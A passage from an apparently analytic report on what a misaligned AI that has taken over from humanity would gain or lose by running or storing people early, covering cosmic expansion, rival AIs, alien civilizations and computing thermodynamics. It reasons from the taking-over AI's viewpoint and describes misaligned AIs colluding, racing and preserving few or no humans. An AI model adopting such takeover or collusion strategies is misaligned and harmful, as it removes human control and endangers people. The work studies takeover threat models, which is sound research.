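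The AI has no need to spend its early computing power on designing faster probes, even though this research would be extremely valuable. The table shows that going from 80% to 99% of light speed gives the AI more than five times as many galaxies. But it could launch the probes it had, keep working on the design with far more computing power, and send faster ones later. A probe at 99% of light speed that left a thousand years after one at 80% would overtake it about 4,000 years after leaving, early in a journey of millions or billions of years.

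### How much is lost in a year

If the AI starts a year later, the farthest point it can reach moves in by one light year on the map, for a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the share of galaxies lost is about three times the share of the radius lost:

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3\,\Delta R}{R} = \frac{3}{16.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10}.$$

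This is about one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. Out of about 20 billion galaxies that light could reach, around three go out of range each year. Slower probes lose fewer galaxies but nearly the same share of those they could have reached.

Other counts give about one galaxy a year out of a few billion. The factor-of-three difference arises mostly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, at about half of Ord's density, and their fastest coasting probes cover about half the volume that light does. The same yearly share of their 4.13 billion galaxies is 0.7 galaxies. Pablo (2023), in a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that perhaps a billionth of all attainable value is lost in a decade. That is one part in 10 billion a year, within a factor of two of the geometric result.

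By Ord's figures, an AI that waited a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, rising to about 2% after 100 million years and 20% after a billion. Uncertainty about industrial growth hardly matters on this scale. Going from a square kilometre of panels to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so finishing in 31 years means doubling every seven months. If the AI's industry doubled only once a year, as Binder estimates, the swarm would take 24 years longer, and the AI would lose about four billionths of the reachable universe. Even if it spent 11,400 years launching heavy probes, it would lose at most two millionths.

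Given this rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster by more than one part in 16.5 billion, since the distance they can cover is proportional to their speed.

### If dark energy is weakening

All of these figures assume that the density of dark energy stays the same forever. New measurements have made that less certain. Cosmologists describe dark energy by $w$, its pressure divided by its energy density. A constant density means $w = -1$. To test for change, they usually fit a formula with two free numbers,

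$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1 - a),$$

in which $w_0$ is today's value and $w_a$ describes how it has changed.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern of known size in the way galaxies cluster, and astronomers can use it as a ruler to measure how space has expanded. Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, published the measurements from the instrument's first three years. According to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026), their analysis favoured changing dark energy at 3.1σ when they combined the map with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Adding exploding stars gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue. (If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries.)

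The evidence has since become somewhat weaker. The 4.2σ came from a catalogue by the Dark Energy Survey, which later recalibrated it. With the new version, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) get about 3σ in *Study of dynamical dark energy*. Their results range from 2.1σ to 3.7σ across all the catalogues and formulas they tried. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of data from the South Pole Telescope, finds that two of the three catalogues now give less than 3σ. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) puts the updated significance at 3.2σ to 3.4σ and still considers the evidence convincing. But the cosmologist George Efstathiou, quoted in Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul made the more radical claim that the expansion is not accelerating at all. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating*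 (2026) rejects that claim.

For an AI, the future value of $w$ matters most. Ord explains that light can reach only a finite number of galaxies as long as $w$ stays between $-1$ and $-1/3$. Above $-1/3$, the expansion stops accelerating and the limit disappears. Below $-1$, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

*Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), which combines the full Dark Energy Survey with the DESI map, gives $w_0 = -0.84$ and $w_a = -0.53$, at a significance of only 2.3σ. If $w$ stayed at $-0.84$ from now on, light could reach galaxies up to about 22 billion light years away, and a year's delay would put one part in 7 billion of them out of reach. If $w$ kept rising as the formula predicts, acceleration would end in about 11 billion years, when distances would be slightly less than double today's. No galaxy would then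 be permanently out of reach, so this reason for hurrying would disappear. But the formula is only a convenient summary of the past, and nobody knows whether it holds for the future.

Schilling also mentions the remote possibility that the expansion reverses and the universe collapses. That would bring back a deadline, but probably not one that makes a single year important. Whatever dark energy does, the fraction lost to a year's delay is about $3/R$, where $R$ is the distance in light years that light can still cover on the map. For the loss to reach one part in a million, $R$ would have to be as small as three million light years, not much more than the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Unless something drastic happens to the universe within the next billion years, $R$ is at least about a billion light years, so the loss from a year's delay is no more than three parts in a billion.

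### Starlight that nobody collects

While the AI delays, energy is also lost in the galaxies that stay within reach, because their stars keep burning. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates this loss in human lives that could have existed. Our supercluster, the cluster of galaxy clusters around us, has about $10^{13}$ stars. With advanced technology, the energy of each star might power $10^{42}$ operations a second. If a simulated person needs $10^{17}$ operations a second, the supercluster could support $10^{38}$ people at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses $10^{38}$ lives, or about $10^{29}$ a second. Even if the supercluster supported only biological humans, 10 billion to a star, the loss would be more than $10^{13}$ lives a second.

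These numbers are enormous because the supercluster is, but they are a tiny share of what it could support over its whole future. The sun has about five billion years left, so an AI that could use only sunlight would lose about one five-billionth of the remaining supply by starting a year late. Galaxies happen to go out of reach at about the same rate. Small stars burn for trillions of years, so for them the share is lower.

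An AI that could get energy from matter in other ways would lose much less. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their whole lives. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. The sun radiates about $7 \times 10^{-14}$ of its mass each year, so if the AI could feed the sun's matter to a black hole, it would lose about one part in 850 billion of the energy it could have had by wasting a year of sunlight. That is less than a hundredth of the share of galaxies lost in the same year. Dismantling stars is far beyond present engineering, but the AI would have billions of years to learn how.

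Most of the waste is also unavoidable. Even at the speed of light, the AI would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range and 60 billion to reach 90% of them. Their stars will burn unused until it arrives, even if it leaves a year earlier.

Counting both galaxies and starlight, the loss from delay in the standard model is therefore between about two and four parts in 10 billion per year. This is consistent with Bostrom's rule of thumb that avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which implies a loss of less than one part in a billion per year.

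### What running people early would cost

The next table converts the delays from the growth model into losses, counting only galaxies that go out of reach. Ord estimates that between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars are within range. The last column uses $10^{22}$, so its figures could be ten times too high or too low. The first two rows are simple pauses, and the others assume the AI's computing power doubles every year.

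| What the AI does | Delay | Share of reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops growing for a year | 1 year | $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$ | 3 | 2 trillion |
| Stops growing for a month | 1 month | $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.3 | 150 billion |
| Runs 250 people from the first day | 8 weeks | $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.5 | 280 billion |
| Runs everyone once that takes half its computing power | 1 year | $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$ | 3 | 2 trillion |
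| Waits ten more doublings, then runs everyone | 6 hours | $1.2 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.002 | 1 billion |
| Runs everyone once that takes a millionth | 45 seconds | $2.6 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.000004 | 3 million |

The argument for deferral is right that computing power is worth much more early than late. In the growth model, using one chip for a year on something other than growth delays the AI by one year divided by the number of chips it has. With 50 million H100-equivalents at takeover, the delay is 0.6 seconds. After 32 doublings, when running everyone would take a thousandth of the AI's computing power in the central case, the delay is about four billion times shorter.

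But the AI has very few chips at the start, so it cannot lose much by using them badly. Using all of them on something useless for a year would delay it by a year, and it would lose about one part in 5.5 billion of everything it could ever reach. If it instead spent half of its computing power on people throughout those 32 doublings, it would grow at half speed and need 64 years instead of 32. It would lose about 100 galaxies out of 20 billion because of the extra 32 years.

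Whether this is a small loss depends on what the AI compares it with. Half a galaxy is a lot to give up to run 250 people a little sooner. An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible and had no interest in people would not give up even one star. An AI that wanted to run people but did not care when would still do best to wait, because it would gain something by waiting and lose nothing. The argument for waiting therefore still holds, but the cosmological calculations make it much weaker, because even a very weak reason to run people early would outweigh the loss. An even weaker reason could be enough for an AI that valued additional galaxies less the more it already had.

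In these calculations, small risks matter far more than small delays. Bostrom concluded that people who care about the long-run future should put safety well ahead of speed, and the same arithmetic applies to any patient agent that values resources in proportion to their amount. If the AI spent half its computing power on people for a year, it would fall half a year behind. If doing so also raised its chance of losing everything by one in a million, the expected loss from the added risk would be about 11,000 times the loss from the delay. Early computing power could therefore be very valuable if the AI needed it to survive or to keep control, for instance against a rival growing just as fast.

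## Models of rivalry: other AIs and other civilizations

Several misaligned AIs, rather than one, could take power from humanity together and then compete for everything beyond Earth. Paul Christiano argued that in that case a lead of a few days can win one party a much larger share of the total. He considers such conflicts the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because AIs at war might have to grow quickly or take resources from humans to win.

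### Two AIs growing side by side

Suppose two AIs start with equal computing power, and each doubles its computing power every month. One of them then stops growing for a week. After that week, its rival has $2^{7/30.4}$, or about 1.2, times as much computing power, and this ratio stays the same however long both continue to grow. If they eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their computing power, the AI that paused gets 46% of it instead of 50%.

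An AI without rivals would lose about 3.5 parts in a trillion to cosmic expansion in the same week. Four percentage points is roughly 11 billion times as much.

In general, an AI that pauses for a time $d$ while its equal rival grows with doubling time $T$ ends up with a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{d/T}} \approx \frac{1}{2} - 0.17\,\frac{d}{T},$$

where the approximation holds for pauses much shorter than a doubling time. If both AIs doubled only once a year, a week's pause would cost a third of a percentage point. That is still about a billion times the loss from cosmic expansion.

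In the growth model, an AI that starts running everyone when this takes a fraction $f$ of its computing power ends up with $1 - f$ times as much as a rival that runs nobody. Its share is then

$$\frac{1 - f}{2 - f} \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{f}{4},$$

whatever the doubling time. The table applies this to the central engineering estimate of 20,000 H100s per person and to the 20 billion or so galaxies that light could reach. The last column assumes yearly doublings.

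| Share of computing power that running everyone takes | Doublings since takeover | Galaxies lost to an equal rival | Galaxies lost to cosmic expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 23 | 3.3 billion | 3 |
| A thousandth | 32 | 5 million | 0.004 |
| A millionth | 42 | 5,000 | 0.000004 |
| A billionth | 52 | 5 | 0.000000004 |

An AI with a weak interest in people could easily decide that 5,000 galaxies are worth waiting another ten doublings for. Without a rival, it would gain almost nothing by waiting that long.

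Dividing everything in proportion to size is a fairly mild assumption. In a war, the stronger side might take it all. A simple way to model this is to give an AI with computing power $C_A$ a chance of winning against one with $C_B$ of

$$\frac{C_A^k}{C_A^k + C_B^k},$$

where a higher $k$ makes strength matter more and luck less. With $k = 10$ and monthly doublings, a week's pause lowers an AI's chance of winning from one in two to about one in six. Nobody knows what $k$ would be for a war between superintelligent AIs.

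This also matters only if the rivals are fairly close in size. Under proportional division, an AI that runs people loses about a third as much to a rival a tenth its size as to an equal rival, and hundreds of times less to a rival a thousandth its size. In a reply to Christiano, Soares did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, since one AI might quickly gain a decisive advantage. But even a small chance of a close race is important. If an AI thought there was a 1% chance of an equal rival it didn't know about, its expected loss from a week's pause would still be about 100 million times the loss from cosmic expansion.

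Archiving humanity would also set an AI back against its rivals. Suppose that preserving everyone's brain takes a tenth of the AI's robots for 80 days and that robots are what limits its growth. The AI then falls eight days behind. If robot numbers double monthly, a rival that started out equal would again end up 1.2 times as large as the AI. An AI in a close race therefore has a good reason to preserve only a small sample of people, or nobody. Preserving a thousand people would take one eight-millionth of the work of preserving everyone. This is a problem for the argument for deferral, because a close race is when early resources matter most and also when the AI has the strongest reason not to store everyone.

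### Merging and making agreements

Each AI would like the other to stop racing. Economists have a simple model of such contests. Suppose each AI owns resources worth $B$ and they compete for a prize worth $V$. If they spend $c_A$ and $c_B$ on the race and split the prize in proportion to their spending, the first AI ends up with

$$B - c_A + V\,\frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}.$$

Equal rivals would each spend $V/4$ if they had that much. Just after a takeover, the prize is most of the reachable universe, which is worth far more than everything the AIs own, so each spends all it has. Each ends up with half the prize. If both had agreed to set aside a tenth of their computing power for other purposes, each would have got the same half and kept the tenth.

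Such an agreement is hard to sustain because each side gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on *AI 2027* in which the leading American company has two competitors only a month behind. It describes two ways AIs could solve this problem.

Agent-4, the misaligned American AI, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then joins forces with Deep-1, a misaligned Chinese AI, in something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs work together throughout the Chinese company. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither ever can, so they keep cooperating.

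That does not work with the third AI, Elara-3, which is mostly aligned and works for the United States. Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to defeat the other two, but those two might first acquire weapons that could defeat it. The three therefore agree to divide space. Deep-2, as the Chinese AI is now called, gets 50%, while Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25% each. To enforce the deal, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, which will run on most of the world's AI chips.

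Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. The AIs accept this even though it sets all of them back, which makes sense if they value early computing power mainly as a way of getting ahead of each other.

Each AI's strength when they make the deal still affects its share. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 partly because it has more computing power. So an AI that expects to negotiate has reason to grow as fast as it can until then, and could start running people afterwards without losing any of its share. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 together get more than their strength would justify, because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths that a war would cause.

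The scenario is better evidence that such deals are conceivable than that they are likely. In comments published with it, Daniel Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and thinks the United States might have kept racing or a world war might have followed. According to a footnote, the version in which the deal holds was chosen partly because it was easier to model. Humanity also keeps Earth and a quarter of space, so this is not a takeover as defined here, and no one has to be stored.

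### Races among colonists

An agreement on Earth would also have to cover the probes, which nobody could supervise once they were far away. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what happens without such an agreement. Colonists land at a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Whoever lands first owns the star. Colonies differ in how much they value speed, and over time the fastest come to make up the whole frontier.

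If a seed travels a distance $x$ and the time from one landing to the next is $T$, the frontier moves at the highest speed $x/T$ for which

$$\frac{N}{A} \geq 1.$$

Here $N$ is the number of seeds a colony launches, and $A$ is the number it must launch for one to survive on average. At the frontier, on average exactly one seed from each colony survives to found another. If more survived, some colonists could launch fewer seeds, leave sooner and pull ahead of the rest.

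Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on. A frontier colony that used some of its resources to run people would have fewer left for seeds. It would have to stay longer to make up the difference, and its descendants would fall behind.

But the AI could run people in the solar system, far behind the frontier. Wei Dai raised a similar objection on a mailing list in 1998, suggesting that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders of each region and leave the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long but said someone would have to model it to be sure. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, colonists who fall behind still try to catch up because they inherit their ancestors' preferences. An AI that expanded for the sake of some other goal might have no such preference.

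In two cases of the model that Hanson could solve, colonists do best to launch seeds only once local growth has slowed. If the AI follows this strategy, the scarcity period will probably be over before the race to colonize other stars begins.

Agreements are much easier to make before launch. In a message in the same discussion, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson pointed out that enforcing property rights would slow colonists down, and that the resources needed to catch anyone who got ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Hanson (2008) wrote that the behaviour of our descendants at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A single AI that controlled every launch could give all its probes the same instructions, but would have to make sure that the probes' descendants kept following them.

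In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) examined a race between two groups that send long-range probes from the same starting place. In the simplest case, the group with more resources wins everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations as its rival and uses its extra energy to make them slightly faster.

This can make tiny differences decisive. Suppose two equal AIs launch identical probes at 87% of the speed of light, but one holds back a billionth of its launch energy to run people. Ignoring cosmic expansion, its probes reach a galaxy a billion light years away about ten weeks after its rival's. If the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, the slower AI loses it and every other galaxy that both were aiming for.

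In practice, equal rivals would probably lose far more than a billionth of their energy to errors and bad luck, so the race would not be this finely balanced. Dust between the galaxies also limits how fast a probe can safely travel, and once both sides reach that limit, extra energy no longer helps. The AI could also avoid the problem by launching its probes before running people. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, powering all the launches takes hours.

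A head start is less decisive than a lead in resources, because over very long distances a tiny gain in speed makes up for a year's delay. An AI with fewer resources can still win if its rival chooses a poor strategy. In one of Sandberg's examples, the stronger side uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light years away in 240 years. The weaker side would need 361 years to get there directly. If it first gathers resources from nearby stars for about 7 to 40 years, it can arrive before its rival, in as little as 214 years. The stronger side could prevent this by seizing the nearby stars itself.

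Sandberg also disagrees with Hanson about how much of the available resources such races would use up. Hanson's colonists make many short trips, so selection acts on them over many generations. Probes that fly directly to distant galaxies go through few generations, and fast probes need little energy compared with the resources they can reach. Even increasing that energy about a hundred-million-fold would only require gathering resources from a region 464 times as wide.

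### Grabby aliens

The AI might also have to compete with civilizations from elsewhere. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when that would happen. Its model describes "grabby" civilizations, which expand in all directions at the same constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and keep expanding until they meet each other. No new grabby civilization can arise in a region that another already controls.

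The model has three parameters. The first, $n$, is the number of very unlikely steps that Hanson and colleagues assume life had to pass through to reach our level. If each step would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing all of them within a time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. They estimate $n$ from Earth's history. When a planet completes all the steps in time, the steps and the time left over have the same average length. Earth has about 5.4 billion years in which complex life could evolve, and about 1.1 billion of them remain, which suggests roughly four steps. Life appeared after only about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or so. They use 6 as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

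The second parameter sets how often grabby civilizations appear. Its estimate comes from treating today's date as a typical date for such a civilization to begin. The model also addresses the puzzle of why we are here so early. Most stars live much longer than the sun, and if a civilization needs several hard steps to evolve, most civilizations should appear around those stars in the far future. If grabby civilizations fill the universe first, those later civilizations never appear.

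The third is the speed of expansion. In the model, grabby civilizations already control a large part of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we should see their regions as huge patches in the sky, but we see none. Fast expansion explains this, because the civilizations would arrive soon after their first light, leaving few places from which anyone could see them coming. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit the evidence poorly.

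Using simulations with these parameters, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe and that a civilization from Earth would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Much earlier meetings are possible but unlikely. With 12 hard steps and expansion at three quarters of light speed, there is a 1% chance of a meeting within 6 million years.

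Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the assumed density of galaxies, about twice Ord's, light could reach about 38 billion of them. An AI from Earth would therefore get less than a thousandth of what it could have reached if there were no other civilizations.

These numbers depend heavily on how one reasons from our own existence. A 2022 replication by Tristan Cook, listed in the EA Forum's *Grabby aliens*, compares several methods. One treats us as a random sample from all the observers who might have existed. This favours possible universes with many observers like us, and makes grabby civilizations in our future almost certain. Another treats us as a random sample from the observers who actually exist. Hanson and colleagues implicitly used this method, but Cook finds that it gives about an 85% chance that we will never meet any grabby civilizations.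 That result would reverse if planets around small, long-lived stars are suitable for advanced life. Cook also objects that Hanson and colleagues compare us with observers on planets like Earth when they estimate the number of hard steps, but with all civilizations when they treat the date we appeared as typical.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also argues that machines might expand without leaving signs that our telescopes could detect, so our failure to see an expanding frontier is weaker evidence that there is none. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate expansion speed from the sky if the changes civilizations made were subtle. But the simulated time until two civilizations meet does not depend on that speed, and slower civilizations would meet closer to home.

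### How much territory a late start loses to aliens

Suppose the AI and an alien civilization both expand at the speed of light through static space, and their starting points are $D$ light years apart. If they start together, they meet halfway, at a distance of $R = D/2$ from each. If the AI starts $d$ years late, they meet when

$$(t - d) + t = D,$$

so by then the AI has covered only

$$t - d = \frac{D - d}{2} = R - \frac{d}{2}$$

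light years. A year's delay moves the border by half a light year, since both sides are closing the gap. If the AI has such neighbours in every direction, its territory is roughly a sphere, and the share it loses is about three times the relative change in radius:

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx 3 \times \frac{d/2}{R} = 1.5\,\frac{d}{R}.$$

If both sides expand at some lower speed, the border moves less but is also closer. The two effects cancel, and the loss is $1.5\,d/t_m$, where $t_m$ is the time until they meet. This holds even if the aliens started long before the AI, as long as $t_m$ is measured from when the AI starts. Treating space as static is a reasonable approximation because cosmic distances grow by only about 15% in 2 billion years.

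An AI that delays by a year loses about 0.75 parts per billion of its territory if the meeting is 2 billion years away, and 7.5 parts per billion if it is 200 million years away. These losses are about 4 and 40 times the yearly loss from cosmic expansion. Even if the meeting were only 6 million years away, the loss would be one part in 4 million.

A late start would lose an AI fewer galaxies in a universe with aliens than in an empty one, because it would lose a larger fraction of a much smaller total. An AI that ended up with 30 million galaxies after meeting aliens in 2 billion years would lose one galaxy for every 44 years of delay, while an AI with the whole reachable universe to itself would lose about three every year. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would therefore have less to lose from a delay if the universe were crowded.

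Civilizations might also fight when they meet. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether neighbouring civilizations would go to war or keep peaceful borders. Sandberg assumes that attacking would not be worthwhile, because the defender could destroy its resources before the attacker captured them. If the AI did end up in a war, both sides would have had millions of years to develop technology and weapons, so starting a year earlier would hardly affect the outcome.

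A short delay matters more against rival AIs than against alien civilizations because growth works differently at each stage. On Earth, an AI's industry grows exponentially, so the effect of a delay depends on its length relative to a doubling time of months or years. In space, the AI's territory grows with the cube of time, so the effect depends on the delay's length relative to the hundreds of millions of years before another civilization arrives. If industry on Earth doubles monthly, a one-year delay would allow an otherwise equal rival to double twelve times and become about 4,000 times as large as the AI that waited.

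### How long a race could justify waiting

Early computing power is valuable enough to give an AI a strong reason to store humanity first and run it later only if the AI is in a close race with another AI and the two have no enforceable agreement. That reason lasts until one of them wins, they reach an enforceable agreement, or they run out of room to grow.

In the solar system, the last of these limits the wait. An AI would need about 52 doublings to use all the sun's light, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a month or about 52 years at one a year. Two rivals sharing the sunlight would reach that limit slightly sooner. They might then race to launch probes, but that stage could be very short.

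If the rivals still had no agreement by then, they might go on arming against each other indefinitely. But running everyone on today's chips would take only about a billionth of either side's power. An AI would refuse to spare that much only if it believed its survival depended on the last billionth of its defences.

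## Thermodynamic theory: whether computing gets cheaper by waiting

An AI with no rivals could have a reason to leave its archive untouched for a very long time. Every computer has to get rid of heat, and the same energy may run more computation in a colder universe. The basic law behind this idea is well established, but physicists disagree about whether anyone would gain by waiting.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

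Suppose a memory cell holds a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states before and has only one afterwards. Its entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in, has fallen by $k \ln 2$. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the entropy of something else has to rise by at least as much. If the computer releases heat $Q$ into surroundings at temperature $T$, their entropy rises by $Q/T$. Therefore

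$$\frac{Q}{T} \geq k \ln 2, \qquad E_{\min} = kT \ln 2.$$

The computer has to supply this energy from its own store. This is the Landauer limit, which the table lists for four temperatures.

| Where the heat goes | Temperature | Least energy per bit (joules) | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Today's cosmic background | 2.7 K | $2.6 \times 10^{-23}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ |
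| The background in about 270 billion years | $10^{-8}$ K | $9.6 \times 10^{-32}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{31}$ |
| The final floor, in about 1.4 trillion years | $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ K | $2.6 \times 10^{-53}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{52}$ |

Refrigerating the computer does not get around the limit, because pumping heat from a cold computer to warmer surroundings takes extra energy. $T$ is therefore the temperature at which the heat finally leaves, as Gurses (2026) explains in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*.

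Gurses puts the energy of switching a modern logic gate at $6.5 \times 10^{-16}$ joules, about 230,000 times the minimum at room temperature. An AI could therefore gain a lot from better hardware before the temperature of the universe mattered. It could also move its computers somewhere colder. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, argues that mature civilizations might compute in the outskirts of their planetary systems, because a computer at 10 K can erase thirty times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. But colder computers need larger radiators to shed the same heat. At 12 K, the ambient temperature at 550 times Earth's distance from the sun, radiating one watt takes 425 square metres of radiator.

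The limit also applies only to erasing information. In principle, a computer can run any program reversibly by keeping every intermediate result, copying out the answer, and then running the steps backwards to restore its memory to its original state. It would still have to erase some information to correct errors and to make room for new results. An emulated person who kept learning and forgetting would need both kinds of erasing.

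### Sleeping until the universe is cold

In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that life could use the cooling of the universe to last forever. Krauss and Starkman describe the plan and why it fails in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. Dyson assumed that a creature could run at any temperature if it thought proportionally more slowly. Its rate of energy use would then be proportional to $T^2$, because at lower temperatures it would process fewer bits per second and use less energy on each. At very low temperatures, it could not radiate its heat away fast enough, so it would have to hibernate for a growing share of its time. In a universe that kept cooling forever, it could still have unlimited experience from a limited store of energy.

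The accelerating expansion of the universe ruins this plan because it produces faint radiation at a temperature that never falls. Each moment of thought then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a limited store eventually runs out. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied to other parts of the criticism by replacing digital computers with analogue ones, but the plan still fails if the acceleration continues.

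Sandberg and colleagues ask how a civilization could do the most computing with the resources it has, rather than how it could compute forever. Their plan is to expand early and then lie dormant until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. By their estimate, converting Earth's mass to energy when the universe is coldest would power more computing than converting the whole observable universe to energy today.

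The background temperature halves each time cosmic distances double. At Ord's long-run figure of 12 billion years per doubling, the background would take about 340 billion years to cool to $10^{-8}$ K and 1.2 trillion to reach the floor. These figures roughly match the 270 billion and 1.4 trillion years that Sandberg and colleagues give.

If the background temperature had no floor, waiting longer would always allow more computing, so a civilization that followed Sandberg and colleagues' advice would never compute anything. They call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The floor resolves it, because once the background stops getting colder, waiting gains nothing while matter and machines go on decaying. If dark energy weakened so much that the floor disappeared, they would have the civilization wait until its matter began to decay or its own heat mattered more than the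 background's. An agent might also keep postponing for no good reason, which the section on experiments and records discusses.

The factor of $10^{30}$ applies only at the temperature floor, where a civilization the size of a galactic supercluster would need about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider $10^{-8}$ K more realistic, which would allow about 270 million times as much computing per joule as today's background temperature. At $10^{-8}$ K, the civilization would run on 10 gigawatts and erase $10^{93}$ bits in all, but this would take $5.7 \times 10^{44}$ years, and protons may not last that long.

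Even a gain of 270 million builds up very slowly. In the long run, waiting a year reduces the energy needed for erasing by about one part in 17 billion. If the AI's chance of losing its energy store were higher than one in 17 billion a year, it would on average lose more by waiting than it gained. The long sleep would make sense only if the AI were extraordinarily safe and sure about physics. One reader of a forum post about the paper by Sandberg and colleagues objected that no civilization can be sure how or when the universe will end. Another thought that civilizations that spent their energy on growth would take over from those that slept.

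### Putting the entropy somewhere else

A more basic objection comes from the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson, in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Bennett helped found the theory of reversible computing in the 1970s. The second law says that the entropy from an erased bit has to go somewhere, but any system that is not yet in equilibrium can take it, not just the cosmic background.

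A computer uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum for its energy. Erasing one bit of error uses one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky.

To find where the case for waiting goes wrong, they built a simple model of it. A computer has a memory tape of $N$ blank bits. Whenever it makes an error, it swaps the faulty bit onto the tape, which slowly fills with random bits. A machine can erase the tape by using energy from a store to push the entropy into a huge heat bath, which represents the cosmic background and cools over time. The store can supply plenty of energy but cannot absorb any entropy. Erasing a full tape then takes

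$$W = N k\,T(t) \ln 2,$$

where $T(t)$ is the temperature of the bath at time $t$. The same store erases more bits if the computer waits, just as Sandberg and colleagues say.

The unrealistic part is the store. Real sources of energy are things like hot stars next to cold planets, and these can absorb a lot of entropy. Suppose the AI has two equal blocks of matter at temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$, each with heat capacity $C$ (the energy needed to warm it by one degree). An ideal engine lets heat flow from the hot block to the cold one and uses the work to erase the tape, pushing the entropy into the cold block. This can go on until both blocks reach the average temperature. By then the AI has erased

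$$N = \frac{C}{k \ln 2} \ln \frac{(T_1 + T_2)^2}{4\,T_1 T_2}$$

bits. The temperature of the background does not appear in this formula, so the AI can erase just as many bits today as in a trillion years.

Waiting starts to matter only when such differences are gone. Suppose all of the AI's matter has reached a single temperature $T_R$, and the only difference left is between this matter and the colder sky. Before the matter cools to the temperature $T$ of the sky, the AI can erase

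$$\frac{C\,(x - 1 - \ln x)}{k \ln 2}$$

bits, where $x = T_R/T$ is the number of times hotter the matter is than the sky at the start. A "greedy" AI uses this difference at once and then exploits every further drop in the sky's temperature as it happens. A "patient" AI waits until the sky is as cold as it will get and runs its engine once.

If the matter starts at 300 K and the sky at 2.7 K, the greedy AI erases about 104 units in its first round, where one unit is $C/(k \ln 2)$ bits. It erases practically nothing afterwards, because when the sky cools by a small amount $\Delta T$, the next round yields only about $\frac{1}{2}(\Delta T/T)^2$ units. Halving the steps doubles their number but quarters the yield of each, so the total from these later rounds shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller. The patient AI waits until the sky reaches $10^{-8}$ K and erases 30 billion units, nearly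 300 million times as much.

Even at this stage, the AI could avoid waiting if it had some spare matter. It could build a large insulated box around a region of empty space, trapping the background radiation inside, and move its entropy into that radiation. Because the AI controls the box, it can reverse the process later. It suffers a permanent loss only when it lets entropy escape into the open sky while the sky is still warm.

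According to Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, waiting is worthwhile only after the AI controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent the waste of that matter's negentropy, and has used the matter until everything is at the same temperature. Until then, the cooling sky is one more reason for the AI to take control of matter quickly.

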